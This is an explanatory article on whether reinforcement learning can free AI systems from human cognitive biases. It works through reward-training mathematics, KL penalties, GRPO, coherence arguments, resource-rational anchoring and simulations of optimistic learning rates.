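# Can reinforcement learning take AI systems past human cognitive biases?

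## What the claim says and what counts as a bias

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that lead to higher rewards. Programs trained this way have beaten the best human players at Go and chess, and AI companies now apply the method to language models as well. Because the reward can depend on results instead of on matching human examples, some researchers expect the method to take AI systems past the limits of human thinking. Those limits include cognitive biases, the systematic errors of judgement that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s.

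The best-known advocates are David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and co-author of the field's standard textbook. How far their argument applies depends on what counts as a bias and what it would take to get past one.

### How reward training works

In a simple example, a program repeatedly presses one of two buttons. Button A gives one point on 30 per cent of presses, and button B gives one point on 60 per cent. The program isn't given these percentages, and each press reveals only the result for the button pressed. Researchers call this a bandit task, after "one-armed bandit", a nickname for the slot machine. The program's policy, the rule that sets the probability of each action, starts by giving each button a 50 per cent chance.

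Suppose the policy stores a single number θ and presses B with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 gives p = 0.5. A simple learning rule adds α·r·(1 − p) to θ after a press of B and subtracts α·r·p after a press of A, where r is the reward and α is a small step size. With α = 0.1, one rewarded press of B moves θ from 0 to 0.05 and p from 0.5 to about 0.512. An unrewarded press leaves θ unchanged. A rewarded press of A lowers θ, but B produces a reward twice as often, so the average change in θ per press is 0.3·α·p·(1 − p), which is always positive. With small steps and enough presses, the program learns to press B nearly every time without ever being shown an example of a good press.

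In a language model, the "buttons" are all the texts it could write next, and the policy is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. The model starts reinforcement learning already favoring some texts over others, because in pretraining, the first stage, it learned to predict human-written text. Any regularity in that text helps with prediction, including the regular mistakes of the people who wrote it.

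The language models behind most chat products then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually add a penalty for straying far from the reference model, the version from before reinforcement learning, which deliberately preserves some of what the model learned in pretraining.

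A verifiable reward comes from checking a result, such as whether a sum is correct, a program passes its tests, or a player wins a game. Such checks allow training on a large scale. According to *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

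### What counts as a cognitive bias

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a normative standard, which is the rule that defines the correct or consistent judgement. "Systematic" means that the errors go in the same direction each time rather than occurring at random. Five biases come up often in research on AI systems, and each breaks a different rule.

| Bias | Example | Standard it breaks |
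| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | A valuer who has just read a high file number puts a higher price on the house | Information with no bearing on a quantity should not move the estimate |
| Framing | A patient accepts an operation with "90 per cent survival" and refuses it with "10 per cent mortality" | Two descriptions of the same facts should lead to the same choice |
| Conjunction fallacy | A juror thinks "he fled because he was guilty" more likely than "he fled" | "A and B" cannot be more probable than A alone |
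| Sunk cost | A firm finishes a factory that will never earn back the remaining cost, because it has already spent so much | Only costs and benefits still to come should count |
| Overconfidence | Of the claims an analyst calls 90 per cent certain, 70 per cent come true | Calibration: claims made at 90 per cent should come true 90 per cent of the time |

People disagree about which standard to apply. In their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) found no single definition of a rational agent in AI research. On one definition they report, perfect rationality means maximising expected utility with every action. Bounded optimality only requires an agent to do as well as any other agent with the same computing resources. A mental shortcut that sometimes gives a wrong answer is a defect under perfect rationality, but may be faultless under bounded optimality. The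 same problem arises with the button-presser. If it sometimes tries A to check that B is still better, each of those presses is a bad bet on its own, but without some of them it could not have learned which button to prefer.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also write that language models can look irrational without failing at their developers' goals, because testers judge them by a different standard from the one used in training. Reward training closes that gap only if the reward reflects the tester's standard.

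Two other uses of the word "bias" cause confusion. Statisticians call an estimate biased when its average over many samples differs from the true value. This kind of bias need not be a failure of judgement, because it can make an estimate more accurate. Suppose the program has pressed B once and wants to estimate how often B pays. The raw frequency is either 0 or 1. Its average is the true value, 0.6, so it has no statistical bias, but its mean squared error is 0.24. If the program adds two imaginary earlier presses, one paid and one unpaid, the estimate becomes 1/3 or 2/3. Its average falls to 0.53, which makes it biased, but its mean squared error drops to about 0.03.

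Machine-learning researchers also use the term "inductive bias" for the built-in assumptions that let a learner generalise from cases it has met to new ones. The button-presser assumes that payoffs tomorrow will resemble payoffs today. A neural network treats similar inputs alike, and its architecture determines which inputs count as similar. A learner with no such assumptions could memorise the past but would have no basis for any prediction. Silver seems to accept something like this. Buteau's *Lessons from David Silver* quotes him from an earlier interview as saying "You never truly have a blank slate." So if "unbiased system" means anything, it means a system free of cognitive bias by some named standard, not a system without assumptions.

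### What it would mean to get past human biases

Someone who expects AI to get past human biases might mean that it will get better results than people, that it won't show the human pattern of errors, or that irrelevant features won't affect its judgement. These are easy to confuse, but a system can have any one of them without the other two.

A program can outperform people and still share their bias. Suppose both estimate what houses will sell for, and each form carries a file number unrelated to the house. Human valuers miss the sale price by 10 per cent on average, and their estimates are higher when the file number is high. A program that misses by 4 per cent may still be influenced by the file number in the same way, though less strongly. This would be likely if the program learned from human valuations.

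A different program ignores the file number but adds a little to its estimate for every letter in the street name. No human valuer makes that mistake, and a tester who took every question from human psychology would never look for it. The program doesn't show the human pattern of error, but an irrelevant feature still affects its estimates, which could well be worse than a person's.

A program that irrelevant features don't affect can still be useless, as it would be if it returned the national average price for every house. It can also still show human biases. A valuation program could ignore the file number, the street name and the wording of the form, and still give "90 per cent" price ranges that contain the true price only 60 per cent of the time. This overconfidence, like the conjunction fallacy, can occur without an irrelevant feature to trigger it.

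The file number is a convenient example because it is plainly irrelevant, but real cases are less clear. Valuers' estimates also move towards an asking price, and some of that movement is correct because sellers know things about their houses. Only the rest is anchoring, and identifying it requires knowing how much information the price carries.

### Three strengths of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that reward can remove a particular bias, such as anchoring. One careful experiment would establish it. Researchers would measure anchoring in a model, reward answers that the anchor does not move, and measure again on new questions.

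The middle form of the claim is that reward from real outcomes removes the biases that lower reward. If the valuation program earns reward for accuracy, and file numbers vary at random, then estimates that drift with the file number earn less reward, and training should gradually remove the drift. If the reward depends only on the central estimate, the overconfident ranges don't lower it, and the middle form gives no reason to expect them to improve. A bias that lowered reward throughout a long training run and still survived would be evidence against the middle form.

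The strong form of the claim is that enough optimisation yields an unbiased system. This includes removing biases that don't reduce the system's reward, and even those that increase it. The claim is hard to refute because a defender can attribute any remaining bias to too little training. To be worth testing, it must specify the reward, the standard for judging bias, and why maximising the reward should lead the system to meet that standard.

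### What Silver and Sutton argue

Silver and Sutton argue that imitating people can make an AI system competent at many tasks but probably cannot make it superhuman in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, where the best human data will soon run out. RLHF does not remove this limit, because raters judge an answer before anyone has observed its consequences. Silver and Sutton call this "human prejudgement" and hold that an agent rewarded this way cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

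Their remedy is grounded reward, a signal that arises from the environment. A language tutor could earn reward from its pupil's exam results, and a system that designs materials could earn it from measured tensile strength. People can also supply grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was good. An expert's score for the recipe is not grounded, because the expert gives it before seeing the result.

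Silver and Sutton discuss bias directly in one passage, where they write that an agent that imitates human thoughts and answers may inherit "flawed assumptions or inherent biases" from them. For example, an agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by animism, the belief that spirits inhabit things. An agent trained on texts from 1,000 years ago might have reasoned in theistic terms, and one trained on texts from 300 years ago in Newton's terms. People moved beyond each method of thought by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles, and Silver and Sutton conclude that an agent must likewise test what it has inherited against the world.

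That argument works well for theories but is much weaker for cognitive biases. Animism is a belief about what the world contains, while anchoring is a way of mishandling evidence, so someone who accepts modern physics can still anchor. The history even counts somewhat against the argument, because the people who replaced animism with mechanics did not first rid themselves of overconfidence or the sunk cost fallacy. Experiments corrected their theories but left their minds much as they were. Silver and Sutton also say that an agent needs grounding to overturn bad methods of thought, but they do not claim that grounding is sufficient.

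"Grounded" rewards can still reflect human judgement. Their list of possible signals includes sales, visits, stocks and likes, all of which record people's choices, including biased ones. They would also let users steer the reward. A neural network would combine signals from the environment according to the user's goal, and would be corrected over time based on the user's satisfaction. They see this as a safeguard against a badly chosen reward, but with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". It would also let human ratings, which have their own biases, influence the reward again.

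Silver and Sutton come closest to the strong form in the "reward is enough" hypothesis, from earlier work with two colleagues. It holds that optimising a single reward signal very effectively may be enough to produce broadly capable intelligence, because even a simple goal in a complicated environment demands many skills. To conclude that the resulting system would be unbiased, one must also assume that unbiased judgement is among those skills. It surely is for some goals, but Silver and Sutton do not argue that it is for all of them, and most of their claims are about getting better results than people do. They also expect such agents to reason in non-human ways, which bears on the human pattern of error, but they do not discuss whether irrelevant features would still affect an agent's judgement.

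### The flat Earth and Ineffable Intelligence

In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver compared human data to a fossil fuel, a shortcut that runs out. He also described a thought experiment in which a large language model is released into a society that believes the Earth is flat. Unless the model can interact with the world, Silver said, it will remain a flat-Earther, even if it keeps improving its own code.

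This is a fair description of what text prediction rewards, since "the Earth is flat" is the likely next sentence in that society. It assumes that the society's books hold no usable evidence to the contrary, such as sailors' reports of ships that sink below the horizon hull first. Interaction alone would not necessarily correct the belief. A delivery robot rewarded for short routes within one town could collect all the available reward and treat the Earth as flat forever, because a flat map is wrong by only a few millimetres over ten kilometres. A navigator that crosses oceans would lose reward by holding the same belief. The thought experiment therefore supports the middle form of the claim, in which errors disappear when they reduce reward. Like the animism example, it concerns a false belief.

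Silver is now building a company on the idea. He left Google DeepMind and in January 2026 became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion. By September it had hired six people with the title of cofounder, four of them Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. Sequoia Capital, which co-led the round, calls the bet "genuinely contrarian" in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*.

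Ineffable plans to do without human data, which goes further than the 2025 essay. Silver and Sutton allowed that a small amount of human data might set off a large amount of autonomous learning, and AlphaProof started from a hundred thousand human proofs. In June, a Google Cloud (2026) press release announced a computing deal with Ineffable and included the company's description of its planned "superlearner", which is meant to discover knowledge and skills endlessly "without relying on human data". The company expects it to rediscover language, science and mathematics and then surpass them. In the same release, Silver describes AI that "transcends human limitations" in science, mathematics and technology.

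These statements by a founder and his business partner are aims for knowledge and invention, and neither mentions cognitive bias. A system that never reads human text cannot copy anchoring from it, which is an advantage if the plan works. But Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi distinguish between biases that enter through human data and irrational behaviour that comes from how a system is built. Training without human text addresses only the first, and people would still choose the superlearner's reward, environment and learning rule.

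## Theory: what maximising reward removes and what it leaves in place

The two-button program is enough to show why we might expect reward to remove biases. Suppose button A is a biased answer to some question, button B is an unbiased one, and the unbiased answer earns g more reward on average. The average change in θ per answer is then g·α·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unbiased answer. As long as g is positive, enough training almost eliminates the biased answer, as it did button A, and nobody has to recognise the bias or explain to the system what is wrong with it.

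The same expression shows where the argument can break down. With g at zero, training gives no push in either direction. With g negative, it strengthens the bias. With p close to zero, even a large g moves θ very slowly. The expression also assumes that the policy can put p anywhere between 0 and 1, and it covers only the question used in training. So the argument needs five conditions:

1. The reward tracks the truth. Sale prices do this for a valuation program. The satisfaction of sellers, who like high valuations, does not.
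2. The bias costs reward in training. If every training form carried the same file number, a program that drifted towards file numbers would lose nothing by it. In some simulated environments a bias such as optimism even earns more than accuracy.
3. The better answer gets tried. Training can only reinforce answers that the system gives.
4. The network can represent a policy without the bias.
5. The lesson carries over to new situations. A program that has learned to ignore file numbers may still drift towards a telephone number.

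A reward can be useful even if it tracks the truth imperfectly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) treats training with an unreliable checker as a bandit task with several good and several bad options. Suppose the checker passes 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. The gap in average reward between correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.7, which slows training but doesn't misdirect it. Errors are more serious when they favour the same answers as the bias. Suppose the checker is a person who has seen the same anchor and passes 90 per cent of anchored answers but only 60 per cent of the others. The gap between unanchored and anchored answers is then −0.3, and training makes the anchoring worse.

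A network that is too simple can keep a bias even under a perfect reward. For example, a valuation program might have to give the asking price the same weight for every house. If the asking price equals the true value for half the houses and is a random figure with the same average and spread for the other half, a weight of one half gives the smallest mean squared error. The program therefore moves every estimate halfway from the average price to the asking price. This is anchoring when the asking price is random, and more training won't remove it because any other single weight earns less reward. A program that could tell informative asking prices from random ones would do better.

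Theory alone can't predict whether what a model learns in training will carry over to other questions, so this is mostly a matter for experiments. The reward changes the policy on the training questions, and its effect on other questions depends on which ones the network treats as similar. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran the right kind of test in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*. They trained models to resist claims such as "90% of people choose X" and then tested them on claims about expert opinion.

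### What the reference model preserves

The penalty for straying from the reference model is usually b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new probability and its reference probability, and average that over the answers the new policy gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. The policy that maximises average reward minus this penalty has a simple form:

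new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / b)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the best policy, moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another cannot improve the objective. Moving it to an answer adds that answer's reward and subtracts both a constant and b times the logarithm of the answer's probability ratio. The reward minus b times the log ratio must therefore be the same for every answer, and solving for the new probability gives the formula, which physicists call the Boltzmann distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists had derived it by the mid-2000s, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

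If a model gives the biased answer 90 per cent of the time, the odds in favour of the bias are 9 to 1. A reward gap of g multiplies those odds by exp(−g/b). With a gap of 1 and b = 0.5, the odds fall to 9 × 0.135, or about 1.2 to 1, so the model still gives the biased answer 55 per cent of the time. The table gives the remaining share for other values.

| Reward gap | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
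| 1 (the bias always costs the point) | 55% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 (the bias costs one point in ten) | 88% | 77% |
| 0 (the bias costs nothing) | 90% | 90% |

A gap of 1 is a generous assumption. Anchoring, for example, often shifts an estimate without making a correct answer wrong. If a habit makes one answer in ten wrong, and the model either has the habit or doesn't, the gap is 0.1 and most of the habit remains at both settings. Reducing the habit from 90 per cent to 1 per cent requires a gap of about 6.8 times b.

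The bottom row matters most for the strong form of the claim. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) states the same formula for bandit tasks and notes that the optimal policy is unique. So when a bias does not reduce reward, the only optimal policy keeps it at exactly 90 per cent. If training noise lowered the share to 80 per cent, the penalty would push it back up.

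If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, the optimal policy can never produce it, because the penalty would be infinite. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that if the reference model never succeeds at a task, the optimal policy is the reference model itself. Even as the penalty weight b approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those to which the reference model already gives some probability.

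Some recent methods drop the penalty. The main experiments in *ThinkPrior* (2026) run without it, and the training objectives in *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) and *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) don't include it. Without the penalty, the percentages above no longer limit how far the bias can fall. Enough training could in principle remove the bias completely with a gap of 0.1, but with a gap of zero, reward still doesn't favour removing it.

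Dropping the penalty also causes problems. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), models trained from scratch with a standard method got worse over time when reward came only at the end of a task and there was no penalty, although the penalty in those tests tied the policy to its own recent version and not to a pretrained model. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces a related problem to the goal of maximising average reward, which pushes a policy to settle on a few outcomes. The penalty counteracts that push but doesn't remove it, and a weak penalty may not be enough. Ideally, training would filter out wrong answers and leave the relative frequencies of right ones unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the network can't represent that ideal, a weak penalty (small b) drives it towards an ever narrower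 set of correct answers. A model that has lost its variety also tries fewer alternatives, which makes its remaining biases harder to remove.

### Answers the model never tries

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for training on verifiable rewards, is the easiest case for calculating how rarely a model can give the unbiased answer and still learn from it. The model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. If one answer in a group of eight earns a point and the rest earn nothing, the successful answer scores about 2.5 and each of the others about −0.35.

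If all eight answers earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the answers were wrong. So if the model gives the same biased answer eight times and all eight are marked wrong, the group has no effect on the bias.

If 1 answer in 100 is unbiased and only unbiased answers earn reward, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 per cent. The other 92 per cent of groups contribute nothing to training. *ThinkPrior* gives the chance of a mixed group, one with both successes and failures, at other success rates: 34 per cent when 1 answer in 20 succeeds, and 99 per cent when half do. Useful groups are therefore rare when unbiased answers are rare, but *ThinkPrior* also shows that a group with one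 success carries the same total weight, measured by the sum of squared scores, as an evenly split group.

If 1 in 100 attempts is unbiased, learning starts slowly. About 77 in a thousand groups would include an unbiased answer, and learning would speed up as those answers became more common. At 1 in a million, only about one group in 125,000 would include one, and few training runs are long enough to overcome that delay. Reward is therefore much better suited to removing a bias that occasionally lapses than one that shapes every attempt a model makes.

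*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt failed and the model's performance, across checkpoints of two versions of GRPO. This fits the arithmetic but doesn't show how much the lost signal lowers performance, since a weaker model would fail every attempt on more problems anyway.

The limit partly reflects the design of GRPO. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) replaces the group average with a fixed reference point, so that every wrong answer scores −1 even when all eight are wrong. Pushing probability away from wrong answers must push it towards other answers. The paper proves that a small step of this kind raises the chance of success, provided that chance is above zero and responds to changes in the network. But the size of the push depends on how strongly the chance of success responds. In the two-button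 policy, the response is p·(1 − p), which is only about 0.01 when 1 answer in 100 is unbiased.

Other methods look for successes more actively. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses an exploration stage to find questions that the model almost never gets right. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* proposes using a small add-on to the network when the model samples answers to questions on which no attempt earns reward.

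Language models explore poorly by default. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models bandit tasks with 10 buttons and 50 turns. Averaged over 64 tasks, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the buttons and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried only 45 per cent. The models mostly stopped exploring after about ten turns because they kept going back to the best button they had found so far. Reinforcement learning on such tasks made them explore more, though still less than they should. A model that commits early gets no reward from the options it skips, so it has no evidence that skipping them was a mistake.

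### Cues that are usually right

Some behaviour that looks like a bias increases reward. Suppose a model answers questions with two options, and its own reasoning is right 70 per cent of the time. Each question comes with the answer most people chose, which is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the model's own reasoning is right.

The model and the majority disagree when exactly one of them is right. The model alone is right on 14 per cent of questions (0.7 × 0.2), and the majority alone on 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). So when they disagree, the majority is right in 24 cases out of 38, or about 63 per cent. A model that always defers to the majority raises its accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent.

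Reward would produce this deference even in a model that started with little of it. In a conflict, deferring earns 0.26 more reward than holding firm. With b = 0.1, a model that initially defers in 10 per cent of conflicts would defer in about 61 per cent at the optimum.

If the majority is instead right only half the time, the model alone is right on 35 per cent of questions and the majority alone on 15 per cent, so the majority is right in 30 per cent of conflicts. Deferring then lowers the expected reward by 0.4 per conflict. With the same penalty, a model that starts by deferring in 90 per cent of conflicts ends up deferring in about 14 per cent.

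In their method, Epistemic Independence Training, Wang and colleagues arrange the training questions so that the majority supports the right answer exactly half the time. They argue that even a weakly informative cue may be worth exploiting. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time overall shouldn't generally defer to a majority that is right 60 per cent of the time, but it gains by doing so on hard questions where its own reasoning is right only 55 per cent of the time. With two options, a cue is useless at every level of confidence only if it is right half the time.

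Whether the deference is a bias depends on the standard. Wang and colleagues want the model to give the same answer with the cue as without it. Under probability theory, the model should take the cue into account when majorities are informative, because ignoring a source that is right 80 per cent of the time discards evidence. But when the model is shown an invented majority, it will defer as if that majority were also right 80 per cent of the time, and a tester will record a conformity bias. More training on the original questions would not help, because deferring is the best policy for those questions.

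### Coherence arguments

The calculations so far each deal with one bias. Coherence arguments are meant to show, more generally, that a sufficiently capable agent will have consistent preferences, whatever it was trained to do. That conclusion is closer to the strong form of the claim.

The idea is that inconsistent preferences let others exploit an agent through what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent with a ticket to Oslo would pay £1 to swap it for one to Paris, £1 to swap Paris for Rome, and £1 to swap Rome for Oslo. After three trades, it has a ticket to Oslo again and is £3 poorer.

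Inconsistent beliefs are exploitable too. An agent that commits the conjunction fallacy might give "he fled because he was guilty" a 40 per cent chance but "he fled" only 30 per cent. It will then pay 40p for a ticket worth £1 if he fled because he was guilty, and sell for 30p a ticket worth £1 if he fled for any reason. The agent is now 10p down and cannot recover the money. If he fled out of guilt, the two tickets cancel out. If he didn't flee, neither ticket pays. If he fled for another reason, the agent owes a further £1.

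Some writers on AI safety conclude from cases like these that advanced agents will act as if they were maximising expected utility, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. They argue that advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies, and that certain theorems show an agent risks doing so unless it acts this way. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

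Elliott Thornley's 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems* argues that no such theorems exist. In the best-known candidate, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but the theorem doesn't mention exploitation. Dutch book arguments, like the one about the fleeing man, involve sure losses, but they constrain beliefs rather than preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

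Completeness is the axiom Thornley thinks an agent can safely violate. It requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone can't rank a job in Lima against a job in Oslo. If they were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in Oslo would make them prefer Oslo. If it doesn't, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. An agent with such a gap might turn down Oslo to keep the Lima offer, then swap Lima for the Oslo job at £100 a year less, ending up with a worse offer than one it had already refused.

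Thornley proposes that an agent should never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this rule may still choose freely between Lima and Oslo, but won't take the reduced Oslo offer after refusing the full one. Thornley shows that the rule blocks every money pump of this kind and never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. The agent is then safe from exploitation without having to maximise expected utility.

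Rohin Shah replied in the comments with a small theorem. If an agent puts a price on every switch between possible worlds, and no sequence of trades can pump money out of it, then its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. Shah granted that no coherence theorems exist in Thornley's sense, but he called that sense odd because plain-English summaries of theorems often leave out some of the assumptions. He also thought others had already raised the problem with completeness. They agreed that theorems of this kind apply only to agents that already have preferences of the right form.

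A perfectly coherent agent would avoid the conjunction fallacy and some framing effects, but it could still be overconfident. An overconfident forecaster's probabilities can be fully consistent with one another, and so can those of someone who believes the Earth is flat.

For a trained system, it also matters whether anything in training exploits the inconsistency. Shah acknowledges this weakness in his own theorem, since there may be nobody to run the money pump. Training on questions with checkable answers does penalise some inconsistency. If two wordings of a sum have the same answer and the model gives different ones, at least one is wrong and loses reward. A choice between surgery and no surgery has no correct answer to check against. If the "90 per cent survival" and "10 per cent mortality" wordings appear in separate training questions, and the reward accepts either choice, a model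 can stay inconsistent indefinitely without losing reward. The reward gap is then zero, and the bottom row of the table applies.

A trainer could change that by pairing the two wordings and rewarding agreement, or by making the model trade against opponents who look for circular preferences. Even then, the pressure on the model would be only as strong as the reward it lost. A money pump that takes one hundredth of a point in one of every thousand training episodes lowers average reward by 0.00001 points. A model could also stop the losses but keep its preferential gaps by learning something like Thornley's rule.

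Reward alone can make a policy coherent, as a defender of the strong form might reply, but only if the policy is perfectly optimal, and only in the situations it was trained on. Because reward gives every outcome a number, a policy that maximises average reward is an expected-utility maximiser in its training environment, whether or not anyone tries to exploit it. It can still be inconsistent wherever two choices earn the same reward.

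### When the best procedure is biased

Good optimisation may itself produce some biases, whereas the discussion so far has treated biases as something that better optimisation would remove if they lowered the reward. Research on resource rationality starts from this possibility and applies bounded optimality to the human mind. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, define the best mental procedure as the one that maximises the expected value of its result minus the expected value of the time and mental resources it uses. They consider only procedures that the brain can carry out, which may include counting but not applying Bayes' theorem exactly.

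Anchoring shows how such a procedure can be biased. Suppose someone estimates a quantity by starting from a first guess that is 16 units too low and correcting it in steps. Each step halves the remaining error but takes 1.5 points off their score for effort, and the final answer loses 1 point for each unit of error. The first three steps remove 8, 4 and 2 units, so each raises the score. A fourth would bring the estimate 1 unit closer to the truth but lower the score by 0.5 points, so the best policy is to stop while the estimate is still 2 units too low. The error is systematic because it is always on the same side as the first guess. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi use the term "calculative rationality" for an agent that always finds the right answer, but perhaps too late to use it.

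Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects in people fit this kind of trade-off between speed and accuracy. In their model, which is more elaborate than the example, people make random adjustments to the first guess and accept or reject each one by a rule that would lead to the ideal estimate if they followed it for long enough.

They explain another apparent error, probability matching, in a similar way. If one option pays 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, people often choose the better one about 70 per cent of the time, although they should always choose it. This lowers their success rate from 70 to 58 per cent. But someone who imagines one outcome for each decision and acts on it will behave in exactly this way, and will decide quickly. A study by Vul and colleagues, which Lieder and Griffiths describe, found that imagining a single outcome gives the highest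 rate of reward over time when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. As the stakes rise, imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile, and in experiments people move towards always choosing the better option when more money is at stake.

Lieder and Griffiths conclude that the best procedures for complex decisions generally use approximations that introduce systematic biases, but they don't claim that every human bias is optimal. In one set of planning tasks, people achieved about 86 per cent of the best possible trade-off and agreed with the best strategy only about 55 per cent of the time. In simple perceptual judgements, people tend to gather too much evidence before deciding. Lieder and Griffiths also say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer resource rationality as a method for building models, not as a new standard for judging human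 thought.

This is a more awkward problem for the strong form of the claim than a missing reward. If a system has limited memory, or is penalised for every step of working, perfect optimisation produces the biased procedure and keeps it in place. Extra training doesn't change this result, but extra resources can. In the estimation example, reducing the penalty per step from 1.5 points to 0.1 moves the best stopping point to seven steps, where the error is 0.125 units. An AI system's limits differ from a person's, so the biases that are optimal for it may not be the human ones.

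## Simulations: agents that acquire biases from rewards, environments and learning rules

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true payoffs and can check whether a bias helps or hurts the learner. Some simulated agents have become optimistic because optimism made them more successful, while others have settled on bad options because of a flaw in how they learned. Further training on the same task would preserve the optimism, but correcting the bad choices may require a different learning method.

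### Optimism that pays

In experiments, people who learn by trial and error repeat their choices more often than the results justify. One explanation is that they learn more from good surprises than from bad ones. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, tested whether this kind of optimism is useful. Their agents faced two-button tasks in which each press gave +1 or −1 and revealed nothing about the other button. An agent keeps an estimate Q of what each button pays, and after a result r it updates the estimate for the button it pressed:

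new Q = Q + α₊ × (r − Q) if r was better than expected

new Q = Q + α₋ × (r − Q) if r was worse than expected

An unbiased agent has equal learning rates. An agent with α₊ = 0.4 and α₋ = 0.1 is optimistic. If it expects 0 from a button, a win raises its estimate to 0.4 but a loss lowers it only to −0.1. Three other parameters determine how strongly the agent favours the button with the higher estimate, and how much it tends to repeat or avoid its recent choices regardless of their results.

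The agents could not change these numbers themselves, so Hoxha and colleagues used simulated evolution to find good ones. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 160 presses each. The worst 5 per cent, those that chose the better button least often, left no descendants, and the best 5 per cent left two instead of one. Hoxha and colleagues ran this process for 200 generations and repeated the whole run 100 times for each setting.

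In the standard task, pressing one button won 25 per cent of the time and pressing the other won 75 per cent, and a new learning period began every 20 presses. Optimistic updating prevailed in all 100 runs, whichever of the five starting populations was used. The tendency to repeat choices emerged in anywhere from none of the runs to all of them, depending on the starting population.

The results changed in the richest environment, where the two buttons had winning chances of 45 and 95 per cent. Evolution favoured pessimism there in 64 per cent of runs, though the pessimism was slight, with an average difference of 0.03 between the two learning rates. In the poorest environment, where the chances were 5 and 55 per cent, evolution favoured optimism in every run, and the average difference was 0.52.

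Hoxha and colleagues attribute this to the value of learning from rare outcomes. In the poor environment, the better button wins 55 per cent of the time and the worse one 5 per cent. A win is therefore 11 times as likely from the better button, which makes it strong evidence of which button is better. A loss is weaker evidence because it is only about twice as likely from the worse button (95 against 45 per cent). In the rich environment these figures are reversed, so a loss is more informative than a win.

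The update rule shows how unequal learning rates exploit this. If an agent keeps pressing a button that wins with probability p, its estimate settles around the point where the upward and downward changes balance. Writing k for α₊/α₋, that point is:

average Q = (k·p − (1 − p)) / (k·p + (1 − p))

This formula gives the gap, shown in the table, between the estimates for the two buttons. A wider gap makes it easier to keep choosing the better button.

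| Chances of winning | Gap, equal rates | Gap, good surprises count 4 times as much | Gap, bad surprises count 4 times as much | Runs favouring optimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 55% | 1.00 | 1.31 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 25% and 75% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 45% and 95% | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.31 | 36% |

Rare outcomes cannot be the whole explanation. In the middle row, equal rates give a wider gap than either bias, yet optimism won every time. Hoxha and colleagues also describe optimism as a form of noise cancellation, which fits this case better. Once an agent has found the button that wins 75 per cent of the time, a loss is usually bad luck, and giving it little weight makes the agent less likely to switch away.

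If the buttons often swap payoffs, a loss is more likely to mean they have just swapped. With 31 swaps in 160 presses, about one every five, pessimism won every run. With only one swap, optimism won in 84 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on how the simulation timed the swap.

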